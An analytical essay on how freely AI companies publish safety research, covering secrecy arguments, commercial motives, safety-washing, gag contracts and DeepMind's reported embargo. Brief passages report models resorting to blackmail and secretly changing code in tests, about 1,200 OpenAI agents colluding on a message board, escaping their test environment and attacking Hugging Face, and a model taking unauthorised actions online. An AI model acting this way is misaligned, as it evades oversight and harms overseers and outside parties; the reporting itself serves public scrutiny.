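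Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large and thriving community that shared its results only among its members. They would promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

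Soares had published his own essay, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, shortly before. He guessed that interpretability researchers were not close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth, so he did not ask them to stop publishing yet. But he expected that if the field succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, and would need privacy by then. He also thought it much more important for people doing outright capabilities research to stop publishing. He wrote the essay mainly to keep it acceptable to say that publishing interpretability research involved a trade-off.

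The field had no good way for people at different organisations to share a dangerous discovery, so Lucius thought researchers should get used to confidentiality agreements, even ones that rested only on honor, before they urgently needed them. A reply to Soares's essay went further and proposed central lists of trusted people, agreed levels of security and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Its author expected this to slow research but had no better idea.

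James Payor, who commented on the Hobbhahn and Chan post, objected to recruiting through published work. He argued that many admirers of an interpretability paper work on capabilities and admire it most when it helps them. He compared seeking prestige from them to "drinking from a poisoned well". He thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was great and was glad to have read it, but expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful. He suggested instead holding research workshops and small conferences where the organisers choose whom to invite, and building a community of people who already care about alignment.

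Workshops would probably work for people the organisers already know about, but would do much less for people they have no way of finding. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that publishing is the most obvious way for newcomers to get noticed, and the small circles that share drafts usually leave them out. A physicist who learned interpretability from published papers might never have received an invitation. Guests would also need an employer who valued work that nobody else could read.

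When asked how his idea would work across several organisations, Payor said he mostly meant keeping research within one group. He imagined a version of arXiv where authors could choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities, but he couldn't really picture it working.

Including frontier developers in a closed research community would be a problem because they also employ capabilities researchers. If Anthropic stopped publishing interpretability research, its own model builders could presumably still read it. One commenter on the Hobbhahn and Chan post pointed out that Anthropic, then the field's biggest publisher, had not committed to avoiding capabilities work, and guessed that its interpretability team felt pressure to be useful to colleagues. Another thought the team had almost complete freedom to choose its research. Excluding the companies would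 also be difficult. They now develop most of the important components of cutting-edge language models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so researchers outside them would miss much of what they needed to study.

Work on a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, offers some evidence of what safety work is like in a very small circle. The report covers the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped produce it, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that for several months only a tiny group there could see and discuss all the information from the companies. Cotra reports that many new considerations came up once the companies had finished their redactions and METR could talk to more people. A closed community of hundreds would be less limited,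 but it would still miss some of the considerations that a wider discussion would raise.

### The argument from competition and theft

Amodei made the argument about theft in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (transcript: *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was concerned about industrial espionage against American AI companies, particularly by China, and said many of the companies' methods are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the US government.

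A few lines of code can be worth a lot because training is so expensive. If a run costs a billion dollars, a change that cuts the bill by a tenth saves $100 million the first time a company uses it. Amodei said that better methods were making a given level of model intelligence about four times cheaper each year, so there are plenty of such savings to find. They are also easy to steal. Amodei wanted export controls to keep advanced chips out of China, but those controls wouldn't stop someone from memorizing a few lines of code.

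In the same talk, Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work because understanding these models was a public good. This was consistent with the argument from theft. Anthropic kept quiet about methods that made models cheaper or better, and published research that it had no commercial reason to hide. A rival who read the interpretability papers might build safer models, which Amodei wanted, but wouldn't save much money.

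He can do so only while the two kinds of research stay separate, and his commercial hopes for interpretability suggest that they may not. If Lucius is right about how the two uses are related, the best interpretability results will eventually be worth stealing too. A company would then have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold them, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was acting on.

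The length of a publication delay is one clue to whether its motive is commercial or safety-related. A trade secret loses its value once rivals work out the method or find a better one, so a fixed embargo such as DeepMind's reported six months makes commercial sense. It makes much less sense for someone who fears that a result will speed up dangerous AI, unless they expect alignment research to make a lot of progress in half a year.

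The reason for secrecy also matters for recruitment. A researcher who agrees with Soares may see secrecy as part of doing safety work responsibly, and may even prefer an employer that insists on it. That justification doesn't apply when a company keeps a safety paper private to protect a product, so commercial secrecy is probably harder to defend to the safety researchers a company wants to hire.

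By 2026 companies were applying the commercial argument to outsiders' safety findings too. In September Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said something similar. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in mid-October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

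Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October, though the companies had still been asking for strict control three days earlier.

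An evaluator may need to know something that is a trade secret. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that this overlap led to arguments and redactions. In an example Cotra gives from METR's report, her team asked companies whether their models could think in an internal code instead of readable English. This matters for safety because people can't check reasoning they can't read. The answer also reveals something about how a company designs its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they didn't use such designs. But METR had to show in advance how each question was relevant to the risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

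*Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Outsiders could see almost everything that AI researchers can see, except for the models' parameters and some sensitive data. If people found a practice too dangerous, they could agree to ban it. This would address the danger argument with rules instead of secrecy, but it relies on governments to act before somebody misuses the information.

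Cotra likes the idea but calls it a very tall order because companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Amodei wanted the government to help prevent both losses. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, in which evaluators and companies will still have to agree on what to redact.

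## The case that published safety research mainly serves the company

Some critics suspect that companies publish safety research mainly because publishing benefits the companies. They argue that published safety work recruits people who also help build stronger models, and that a good safety record makes it look responsible to build those models quickly. They also argue that the published record is skewed because the company chooses what appears, and that the best safety researchers end up in a few firms, where they need permission to speak. Any one of these claims could be true of a company even if the others are false.

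### Recruits who help to build stronger models

In the 2023 forum debate about publishing interpretability research, one participant thought Anthropic's interpretability team largely chose its own research, but left aside the possibility that this research could help make models more capable by "making it easier to recruit people". Another participant said that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would probably want to hire Chris Olah and other leading interpretability researchers.

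A critic of Anthropic makes a much harsher case in an essay for the effective altruism community, many of whose members supported the company when it started. The critic admits the essay isn't a balanced analysis. Its best evidence comes from work at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a way of training an AI agent on human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior, and the agent learned from their choices what they wanted, with feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

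Amodei wanted to try this on a system that could hold a real conversation about human values, which required a better language model. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI the critic quotes at length, reports that he and other safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had developed the first GPT model, to train larger and larger versions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei then argued for making its successor as big as possible, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The critic thinks preference training later made these models well-behaved enough to sell.

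Safety researchers can also take ideas about capabilities to their next employer. Geoffrey Irving led research in OpenAI's safety group before he joined DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, Irving soon circulated a memo there in which he argued for scaling up language models.

This is good evidence that people who join a company for safety reasons may end up advancing capabilities. It is weaker evidence about published research, because nobody in the story joined OpenAI after admiring a safety paper. How much harm the safety researchers did also depends on what would have happened without them. The critic thinks no other company was ready to scale so quickly, since Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them. He or she guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But if other companies would soon have done the same, the researchers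 mostly affected which company did it first.

Safety work is harder to separate from product work today because companies want safety teams to improve their products. OpenAI's alignment science researchers, for example, have to build their successful methods into deployed models. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. The critics are right that the company benefits, but its users may benefit too.

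### Making fast development look responsible

The same critic accuses the researchers who scaled up GPT of "safety-washing", meaning that they implied they were making the models safe, or could, while making them more dangerous. The critic found Olah's interpretability research interesting, and supported teams that took it up at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, but objected to how OpenAI and its researchers promoted it. The critic says they gave the impression that people would soon understand the models, while their colleagues increased the computing power behind them about ten-thousandfold in three years.

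The critic also compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told investors. In March 2023 Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. A month later the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months.

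These statements are technically compatible, since a company can do a lot of capabilities research without publishing it. But a researcher who had read only the public statement would have had a poor idea of what Anthropic was planning. The critic concedes that Anthropic's later releases weren't major advances on what rivals had, and that it released models less recklessly than OpenAI did.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word a narrower, testable meaning. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore train a larger model and take credit for its better safety score as progress in safety, when it had only made the model more capable.

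This criticism applies to test scores but has little bearing on research that describes how a model works, such as the Gurnee paper. A benchmark that follows general ability can still measure something that matters, since users benefit if stronger models make fewer factual mistakes. But a company misleads people when it presents that improvement as an achievement of its safety research.

Even frightening results may help a company's image. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, whereas AI executives talk about it openly. According to AlgorithmWatch, such talk makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control the technology. Some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models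 in March 2023, but none of them observed it.

That theory may explain what executives said while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, but it is less useful for judging technical papers. If reassuring results make a company look competent and alarming ones make its technology look important, no result could count against the theory.

### What the company leaves out

A company can skew its published record by blocking papers, as DeepMind has reportedly done, or by deciding who studies a question and how much they get to see. In late August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological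 and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically.

Some members feared they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and no longer know which questions to ask. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google denied that the move would harm safety work and said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

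Both sides were predicting what would happen, so the reports can't show who was right. But if the staff's fears came true, readers of Google's papers would have trouble noticing, because a study that nobody had enough access to carry out doesn't leave a rejected draft behind.

Some people who used to manage the company's public image have been critical too. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who helped craft DeepMind's message after ChatGPT's release and left the company in late 2025, told TIME that "I only told half the story". He was talking about a 15-year career that included Facebook and SpaceX, so his remark is weak evidence about safety papers in particular. Another former DeepMind spokesperson claimed more specifically in September 2026 that the company had kept its staff from speaking about extinction risk.

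DeepMind can't have completely banned discussion of extinction risk, because its people have discussed it in public several times. In April 2025, Fortune reported that a 145-page DeepMind safety paper listed risks that could "permanently destroy humanity" among its examples of severe harm (Nolan, 2025). Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, and was still discussing the risk with the press in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a DeepMind employee put the chance of extinction from AGI at 10% or more.

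A narrower version of the spokesperson's claim could still be true, since a communications department may allow the subject in a long technical paper but steer staff away from it in interviews. One person who gives such interviews has written that company communications staff often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and that listeners should assume a representative of a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

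DeepMind has also distanced itself from other people's warnings. In 2022 the press linked it to a paper on how AI might end humanity because a co-author, Marcus Hutter, worked there. The company told Vice that it hadn't been involved and that many of its staff do separate research at universities. It declined to say whether it agreed with the paper. Another co-author asked for a similar correction, so the company may only have been correcting a mistake.

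### Who may speak

Safety researchers have good reasons to join frontier developers, which have the largest models and a lot of money. Outsiders also encourage them to join. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that many people interested in AI risk consult, was still recommending jobs at Anthropic when the company's critic wrote the essay. As more experts take such jobs, fewer can comment on the companies without worrying about an employer.

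Some Google DeepMind contracts in Britain went further and barred staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (November 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, revealed the restriction on the same day. Both had left over Google's military work, not safety research.

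British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, including about dangers to health and safety. One employee therefore doubted that Google could enforce the ban, but thought it would frighten colleagues anyway. Google told staff at the end of October that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. It has since removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts, but hasn't changed existing ones.

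A ban on criticism still allows people to publish research, and DeepMind's safety team published many papers while some of its colleagues were under these contracts. But if a former employee wrote in a paper that Gemini had deceived its testers and that Google had released it anyway, a lawyer could call that criticism.

Researchers at other companies have spoken openly about the dangers of AI while still employed. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Hubinger also said the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety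 committee the same week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

Bilal Chughtai, who had co-authored papers on Google DeepMind's safety team, waited until he had left the company to warn publicly that AI could kill all humans. He resigned in July and gave the warning in September, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). There is no sign that DeepMind would have stopped him from speaking earlier. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of its alignment team had given their views on arguments that AGI would end in ruin, though they left their names off individual comments and stressed that they weren't speaking for the company.

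These are mostly opinions about the future, which researchers can give without company data. An employee who wants to show that a particular model is unsafe needs test results, which usually belong to the company. Hubinger's bluntness shows that Anthropic tolerates gloomy forecasts from senior staff, but it isn't a reliable guide to what a junior researcher could publish about an unreleased model.

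### Results that make their publisher look bad

The most direct reply to the critics is that companies do publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic has reported that frontier models resorted to blackmail, secretly changed code and helped with fraud in controlled tests. The company didn't have to disclose this, and outsiders might not have thought to run the same tests.

OpenAI's August 2026 report on its own agents was even less flattering. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately built a message board and shared a way out of their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". An attack on another company would have been hard to keep quiet, so the report is weaker evidence of voluntary openness than Anthropic's blackmail tests.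 But OpenAI could have said much less about how the agents had cooperated.

Negative research results, such as DeepMind's disappointing ones with sparse autoencoders, count too.

Publishing bad news may do a company little harm when its rivals have the same problem, because customers who need the product will probably still buy it. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, praised DeepMind for being honest about misalignment in its April 2025 safety paper. But in *Import AI 407*, Clark (2025) also imagined Ford telling a customer that a fault in its cars was "a long-term research challenge", and then agreeing that the customer should feel free to try Chrysler, whose cars had the same fault.

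A company can publish a few embarrassing papers and still give a misleading picture of its research. Suppose it gets 100 safety results in a year, 60 that make it look good and 40 that make it look bad. If it publishes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, 54 good and 12 bad results appear. About 18% of the published results are bad, compared with 40% of all the results. Readers couldn't tell from that share whether the company had been selective or had published everything and had only 18% bad results.

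The critics' argument is weaker against individual papers. If a company publishes a method partly to impress recruits, other people can still test whether it works, as Nanda did when he replicated part of the Gurnee paper. A selfish motive gives readers a reason to check a result, and to wonder which other results they haven't seen, but it doesn't make the result false.

### What outsiders can check

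Outsiders can partly check whether safety researchers also build stronger models. The critic could show this for OpenAI because its researchers put their names on a 2020 paper about scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. Four of them, including Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Companies now publish much less of that research, so a safety researcher could spend half the year on the next model with no public record of it.

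Anyone with enough models and scores can repeat Ren and colleagues' comparison to see whether a company's safety results are improving faster than its models' general ability would predict. It is hard to measure whether the company's papers persuaded an investor or a regulator to trust it.

It is hardest to check what a company's published research leaves out. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, their safeguards and the level of risk. Robson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* that the letter also asked companies to let former employees raise such concerns in public.

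Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. These were separate from the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Medical researchers deal with missing results by registering trials before they run them. An AI company could similarly publish a list of the safety tests it planned for a model, so that readers would know which results had never appeared.

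Former employees can publish their contracts, as Kirsch did, and journalists can count resignations, but neither can tell how many researchers found something worrying, read their contract and said nothing.

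## Do safety teams get more freedom to publish than capabilities teams?

Publication latitude is how freely a team may publish. It involves three questions, and a team can have plenty of freedom on one of them and very little on another:

1. May a result appear at all?
2. How soon may it appear?
3. How much detail may it include?

On 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah discussed a case in which a safety result came out promptly but outsiders could check very little of it. Around the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it also published a report on the model's dangerous abilities. DeepMind concluded that the model was below DeepMind's threshold for dangerous hacking skills, but the report gave no numbers for one of the tests that mattered most for this conclusion. If a company instead holds a paper for six months and then releases it in full, readers can check more of the result, but they get it late.

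### What the companies have written

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing" over time. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI's 2018 statement was a forecast about the company's output, and it gave individual researchers no right to publish. Sharing is also a looser word than publishing, since a company can share a result with only a few other developers or a government. OpenAI didn't mention delays. It also didn't directly address how much detail papers would include, but it committed to driving the "broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community, which would be difficult if papers left out what other developers needed to use the methods. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing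 less, so withholding a paper today to keep an idea from rivals doesn't fit that explanation.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a newer list of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep doing technical alignment work well, but he didn't mention publishing research. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the focus has shifted since the Charter, and the new list strongly emphasises economic benefits.

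The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company doesn't seem to have withdrawn it. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, and quietly giving up the idea of sharing safety research more freely would break that promise. The 2018 passage is therefore slightly more credible than most old web pages, though outsiders would find a silent change hard to spot.

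Anthropic drew a clearer line. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company sorted its research into three types:

- Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. It includes work that makes them more efficient or improves reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless.
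- Alignment science examines whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. It includes mechanistic interpretability.

In this essay, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, but it never quite promised to publish its other research. It wrote that it had focused on releasing a "steady stream of safety-oriented research", which describes past practice, though readers have tended to treat it as a rule.

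The difficult cases are in alignment capabilities. Anthropic admitted that these methods are often economically valuable. It put training on human preferences in this group, although people in the field argue over whether that was safety research. Suppose a team finds a way to train honesty into a model that also makes reinforcement learning use less compute. The method would be both alignment capabilities and capabilities research, and Anthropic didn't explain what it would do with it. Soon afterwards, one reader asked whether the company needed a more precise rule than these labels.

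Anthropic gave a reason to publish commercially useful safety methods, even though it could have kept them for its own products. If other developers see that alignment research makes models more valuable, they may invest more in it, but they have to know about the methods first.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun deployment by March 2023, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This decision was about a product rather than a paper, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to wait when it thought early release would push the frontier forward.

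*Core views* was still online in July 2026, and Anthropic's stated policy on what to publish hasn't changed. But since 2023 Amodei has given other reasons for secrecy, including the risk of theft by foreign spies, and he has said that Anthropic might stop talking about interpretability if it turned out to help capabilities. He therefore has more reasons than before to keep a particular paper private.

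Companies may not stick to such statements. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he was against firm commitments, partly because a company that wants to get out of one can do so. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version used much stronger language of commitment than later versions. He approved of the change because researchers' views of what is safe keep changing. He was talking about safety measures, but a company could abandon a publishing policy even more easily, because outsiders can't see which papers it has withheld.

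### DeepMind's publication rules

Google is more cautious about putting such things in writing. Shah described it as "very paranoid about commitments" and about anything it says it is doing, because it first wants to be sure it can keep doing it. He thought this made Google's statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. This caution also helps explain why the best evidence on DeepMind's publication rules comes from the press.

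Summaries of the Financial Times story of April 2025 differ slightly on the embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes papers that sometimes waited up to six months. Joshua Berkowitz's blog post *Shifting Tides* describes a "potential" six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI, and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports a six-month embargo without qualification. If six months is the maximum, many papers may wait only a few weeks. The summaries also leave open who decides whether a paper is strategic, which is presumably what researchers would most want to know.

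According to Joshua Berkowitz, researchers also had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing. Neel Nanda's description of large organisations in an 80,000 Hours interview helps explain why this matters, though he said he wasn't talking about DeepMind in particular. Once a company has more than about a thousand people, he said, it hands decisions to many of them, and some have the job of protecting one thing the company cares about. If they disagree, the question goes to more senior people until somebody can settle it.

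Requiring several approvals can block or delay many papers even if every reviewer is reasonable. In a hypothetical case where four reviewers each approve 90% of papers and decide independently, only about 66% of papers get past all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they review at the same time, the paper waits for the slowest. A paper that only one reviewer has reason to question is much more likely to pass, so a team whose research is far from the product may have more freedom even without a rule in its favor.

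The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times said DeepMind had stopped two papers. One showed Gemini doing worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked such work to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats both complaints.

DeepMind accepted that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. According to Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind defended the change by saying that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that under the new process researchers learned early which work they could publish, so they didn't waste effort on the rest.

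This is a reasonable defence, since a researcher would much rather hear "no" at the start of a project than at the end. But if people learn early that a subject is closed, some papers will never be written, and the company could truthfully report that it rejects few papers.

The scientists' complaints were mostly about capabilities research. One told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models use the design it describes. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the science start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it just as hard to imagine DeepMind releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, under the new rules. Her example is less convincing, because AlphaFold isn't obviously the sort of generative AI work the embargo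 covered.

The account is also getting old. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who now reports directly to Google's chief executive. Employees told Fortune that this shifted power back to Google's headquarters (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). If the rules exist to protect Google's products, closer control from headquarters seems more likely to tighten than relax them, but the new management may equally have left them alone.

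### Whether the rules catch safety papers

The scientists' account suggests three reasons for DeepMind to hold a paper back: it would help competitors, make Gemini look worse than a competing model, or look like an attack on another company. Nobody quoted in these summaries claims that the rules exempt safety research, and safety papers can raise all three concerns.

Nanda's views on safety research imply that good safety papers will often help competitors. He told 80,000 Hours that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work. Safety research aims to make models do what people want, and customers pay for that. Developers already lose business when a model invents facts, gives in to a jailbreak or cheats on its task to earn a reward in training. Nanda still wanted researchers to favor projects that help safety more than they help capabilities in general.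 But a reviewer checking papers for commercial value would find it in many of the projects he likes best.

Under DeepMind's reported rules, researchers would therefore have the most freedom to publish safety work that nobody is about to use in a product. A study of how a small network learns arithmetic would probably pass. An accurate detector for misuse of Gemini that takes little compute to run might not, since a rival could install something similar. This fits what the company has said. Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the team's work on mitigations is unpublished, and DeepMind warned recruits in a 2025 advert for applied interpretability that they couldn't publish some details of Gemini.

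Safety papers also make models look bad, because researchers have to show that a problem exists before they can claim to fix it. DeepMind doesn't seem to be strict about this. In October 2025, half a year after the Financial Times story, Irpan and his co-authors published their work on consistency training, which reported sycophancy and successful jailbreaks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also offered a remedy, which may have made the findings easier to approve. The blocked paper was a comparison in which a competitor's model did better, and reviewers may mind that more than an admitted flaw.

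The ChatGPT paper is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the rules leave safety research alone. It was security research, which looks for ways an attacker could misuse a system. In *Core views*, Anthropic listed red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, as alignment science, so a similar paper from Anthropic might count as safety research. At DeepMind, Carlini worked on security and privacy, while Shah's team worked on the risks of AGI. The story is therefore good evidence that DeepMind has stopped work that would have protected users, but weaker evidence about how it treats papers from Shah's team.

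DeepMind replied that it follows responsible disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. The delay protects users from attackers who could otherwise exploit the flaw as soon as they read the paper. But responsible disclosure ends in publication, so it can explain why a paper came out late but not why one never came out. It's unclear from the published summaries which of these happened.

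### What DeepMind's safety researchers say about their freedom

Carlini and Shah gave different accounts of paper approval at DeepMind in early 2025, and later interviews add some detail about how much say the safety team has.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team has "quite a lot of autonomy" in deciding what to work on. Wiblin recorded the first part of their conversation in July 2025, a few months after the press reported the new rules. A team that chooses its own projects can pick ones that reviewers are unlikely to block, so some of the safety team's apparent freedom to publish may come from its freedom to choose projects.

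Nanda also thought that industry researchers often have less autonomy than academics, but that differences between teams matter more. He advised applicants to talk candidly with people who already work under a prospective manager. Comparing safety teams with capabilities teams can hide these differences. For example, a safety team that works on Gemini's filters may have less freedom than a capabilities team that works on something Google doesn't sell.

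Shah said his team has an advisory role in decisions about releasing models. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agrees, she can recommend to people above her that the company not launch the model. Dragan used to be DeepMind's head of safety and now co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If the team's papers take a similar route, as Shah's 2025 remark about escalating important cases suggests, publishing them relies on the goodwill of senior people. The team benefits from having a manager who understands safety and has influence over Gemini, but that advantage depends on who holds the job.

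The interview with Shah is most useful on how much detail DeepMind publishes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised the Gemini 3 Pro report and suspected that DeepMind was hiding inconvenient information. One complaint was that DeepMind gave only odds ratios for its tests of how well the model could persuade people. An odds ratio compares the odds of success with the model to the odds in a baseline condition. A ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%, so readers couldn't tell how persuasive the model was. Shah said that another team had run those tests, that he didn't think it was trying to hide anything, and that he expected it to publish a paper with more detail, probably in 2026.

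He gave a different reason for leaving out the numbers from the hacking test. The test was still being developed, and if DeepMind had published the results, it would have had to explain in its next report why the new ones weren't comparable. Wiblin replied that a cynic might find this convenient, since the test was apparently good enough to clear the model but not to describe. Shah answered that anybody who wanted to check the work would need at least as much detail as an academic paper contains, and that DeepMind put its effort into such papers. It had published its evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and later those for stealth and for a model's awareness of its own situation. He thought it had done more of this than most other companies.

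Shah's account suggests that outsiders get the conclusion in a report released with the model and may get the evidence later in a paper. This suits researchers who want credit quite well, because the paper has authors' names on it. It works less well for someone deciding on release day whether to trust the model. Wiblin pointed out that people read the document that comes with a new model and mostly don't read the papers.

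Some of Shah's reasons for leaving out detail have little to do with competition. Much of what DeepMind learns from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and he doubted that many outside evaluators could protect it as well as Google can. A company might also want to keep its algorithmic progress secret to avoid fuelling a race, though he was fairly uncertain about this.

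Another reason is that developers train language models on text from the internet, which can include papers and posts about alignment. Shah said that a few years ago people liked the idea of adding more of this material so that models could help with alignment research, but he thinks the prevailing view is now close to the opposite. Stories about malicious AI may give a model a character to imitate, and a misaligned model that knows every safeguard in detail would be better at evading them. Shah's remedy is to filter the training data. But a company can filter only its own data, so a safety team that publishes a complete description of its safeguards depends on every other developer to filter it out too. Capabilities researchers don't have this reason to leave detail out of their papers.

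Shah mentioned a paper that was about to appear, with code, on how to calculate the amount of step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. He wanted developers to keep this amount small so that people could go on monitoring models by reading their reasoning. Companies guard the designs of their models closely, but this method works for any design, so DeepMind could publish it in full without revealing how Gemini works. Safety researchers may be able to include the most detail when they write about models in general.

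### Why counting papers doesn't settle the matter

Comparing how much safety and capabilities teams publish requires sorting papers into those two categories. DeepMind's total of hundreds of papers a year covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much each side publishes. How the papers are sorted could also change the result. People disagree, for example, about whether training on human preferences counts as safety research, and moving one large group of papers from one category to the other could change which team publishes more.

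Publication counts also leave out unpublished work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team finishes 50 projects in a year and publishes papers on 30 of them, while a capabilities team finishes 25 and publishes 20. The safety team has published more papers but a smaller share of its projects (60% versus 80%), so anyone who judged freedom to publish by paper counts would pick the wrong team.

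The answer can change again if managers rule out publishing on some subjects in advance, as DeepMind's defence of its rules implies. Suppose the capabilities team also completed 15 projects that its managers had marked as internal from the start, so nobody drafted papers about them. Its true share is then 20 out of 40, or 50%, which puts the safety team ahead.

| Invented example | Safety team | Capabilities team |
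| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers released | 30 | 20 |
| Share of projects written up for release | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Share of all projects, including those marked internal | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Embargoes are hard to see in annual paper counts. Suppose a team finishes 20 papers a year at a steady rate, and the company starts holding each new one for six months. Nothing appears in the first half of the first year, so that year's total falls to 10. In every later year the total is 20 again, although every paper is six months late. A count that began in the second year would show no change. Counting also gives equal weight to a full paper with code and a short one that leaves out the method.

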